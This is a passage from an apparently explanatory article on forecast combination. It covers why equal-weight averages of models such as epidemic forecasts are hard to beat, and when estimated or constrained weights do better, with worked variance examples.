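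Training an ensemble was difficult at the hub because some forecasts were occasionally misaligned with the reported data, and teams that did well in one phase of the pandemic often did less well in the next. Ray and colleagues found that trained ensembles could help where some teams had consistently performed well.

Results for influenza are more favourable to trained weights. For the 2017–2018 season, four teams in the FluSight Network combined 21 models by stacking, with weights based on the models' performance in earlier seasons. Nicholas Reich and colleagues reported in 2019 that the ensemble did better on average than each of its component models. It also beat a simple average of all the forecasts submitted to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that season, but that average used a different set of models, so part of the gain may have come from the choice of models rather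 than the weights.

The difference between the two diseases makes sense, because influenza returns every winter and the teams had several comparable seasons from which to learn the weights. COVID-19 had no earlier seasons, and vaccines, new variants and changes in behaviour kept changing the forecasting problem. A health agency facing a new outbreak with two models is closer to the COVID-19 hub's position, but with even less data.

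### Why equal weights are hard to beat

Equal weights have done well for decades. Wang and colleagues report that a simple average outperformed the individual methods in the first large forecasting competition organised by Spyros Makridakis and Michèle Hibon, which covered 1,001 series. In the later M4 competition, an equal-weight combination came third for yearly series. Forecasters call this the forecast combination puzzle, because weights based on performance should in theory do better with enough data.

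#### Small differences in accuracy hardly matter

Suppose two unbiased forecasts have errors with variances of 1 and 1.5, and the errors are uncorrelated. If the better forecast gets weight $w$, the variance of the combined error is

$$w^2 \times 1 + (1-w)^2 \times 1.5.$$

This is lowest at $w = 0.6$, where it equals 0.60. It is 0.625 with equal weights and 1 with the better forecast alone. Equal weights therefore achieve nearly all of the possible improvement over the better forecast.

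Log scores also change little near the best weights, but Amisano and Geweke found that they changed much faster when one model had nearly all the weight, as usually happens with BMA.

The two-forecast example shows this too. If both models predict with normal distributions of the correct width, the better one gains about 0.2 log points per period on average. After 24 periods, the typical odds in its favour are about 130 to 1. BMA then gives almost all the weight to the better model and has an error variance close to 1, even though the best weights are 0.6 and 0.4.

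#### Estimated weights contain errors

Other methods are designed to find the best mixture, but they have to estimate it. In the example, a weight that is off by $e$ adds $2.5e^2$ to the variance. Equal weights are off by 0.1, which adds 0.025. If the forecaster estimates the best weight by regression from $n$ past forecasts, the variance of the estimate is about $0.24/n$, so the expected value of $2.5e^2$ is about $0.6/n$.

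Estimated and equal weights give the same expected variance when $n$ is 24. With 10 past forecasts, the estimated weights give an expected variance of about 0.66, which is worse than equal weights. With 100, they give about 0.606, only 3 per cent better than equal weights, and this assumes that the best weights stay constant for all 100 periods.

Estimating the weights adds more variance as the number of models grows. With $K$ models and $n$ past forecasts, the variance rises by a fraction of roughly $(K-1)/n$, which is about 25 per cent for six models and 20 past forecasts.

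In 2009, Jeremy Smith and Kenneth Wallis attributed the puzzle to the error in estimating the weights, which can easily exceed the gain from using the best weights when those are close to equal. They also supported the common advice to ignore correlations between the models' errors when estimating weights, because these correlations are hard to measure in short records.

In 2016, Gerda Claeskens and colleagues pointed out that derivations of the best weights usually treat them as fixed numbers, but estimated weights are random and may be related to the forecasts they multiply. Unlike a combination with equal weights, one with estimated weights can therefore be biased even if every individual forecast is unbiased, and its variance can be larger than the usual formula gives.

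Optimal pools have similar problems with short records, as the coin example showed. *Practical considerations for optimal weights in density forecast combination* recommends setting aside an additional training period just for the weights, which makes it less likely that one forecast gets all the weight. But for a new epidemic or a quarterly economic series, this extra period may use up most of the data.

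#### Restrictions on the weights

Estimated weights are especially unstable when the forecast errors are highly correlated. If the two errors in the example have a correlation of 0.9, the best weights are 1.35 on the better forecast and −0.35 on the other. The negative weight lets the second forecast cancel part of the first one's error. The resulting variance is 0.96, barely below the better forecast's variance of 1, so a small mistake in the weights could eliminate the gain.

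Most methods rule this out by requiring weights that are non-negative and sum to one. Zou, Vasnev and colleagues (2025), in *A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging*, explain that this restriction is a form of shrinkage, which pulls noisy estimates towards less extreme values. It has the same effect as lowering the estimated variances and covariances of the forecasts that would otherwise receive negative weights. Equal weighting is the strongest form of this shrinkage, because it ignores the estimates altogether.

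### When equal weights fail

Equal weights give the lowest error variance when the models' errors all have the same variance and every pair has the same correlation. They can be far from best when one model is much worse than the others or when the errors are closely related.

For two unbiased forecasts with error variances $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$ and correlation $\rho$, where the first forecast is better, equal weights beat the first forecast alone only if

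$$\sigma_2^2 + 2\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2 < 3\sigma_1^2.$$

The table shows how much larger the worse forecast's error variance can be before averaging stops helping.

| Correlation between errors | Largest ratio of variances at which equal weights still help |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 3.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 |

If the errors are uncorrelated, even a forecast with 2.5 times the variance of the better one is worth including at equal weight. If the correlation is 0.9, a forecast with only 20 per cent more variance makes the average worse than the better forecast alone. Two versions of the same SEIR model would probably be close to the last row, while an SEIR model and a Hawkes process should have less correlated errors.

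Duplicate forecasts cause a different problem. Suppose the forecaster adds a copy of the worse forecast from the earlier example, where the errors were uncorrelated and had variances of 1 and 1.5. Equal weighting then gives that forecast two thirds of the total weight, and the error variance rises from 0.625 to 0.78. With four copies in total, the variance reaches 1, which is no better than using the better forecast alone. Splitting one share among the copies avoids this, as splitting one prior probability does in BMA.

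A very poor model also harms an equal-weight pool more than it harms BMA. With a useless third model added, BMA loses at most 0.41 log points over the whole record, but an equal-weight pool loses that much in every period, or 41 points over 100 periods.

Forecasters can protect an equal-weight combination by using the median or by dropping the most extreme forecasts before averaging. Neither method works when there are only two models. The median of two numbers is their mean, and if the models disagree, the forecaster cannot tell from the forecasts alone which one is extreme. The main evidence that one model should get less weight is therefore its past scores.
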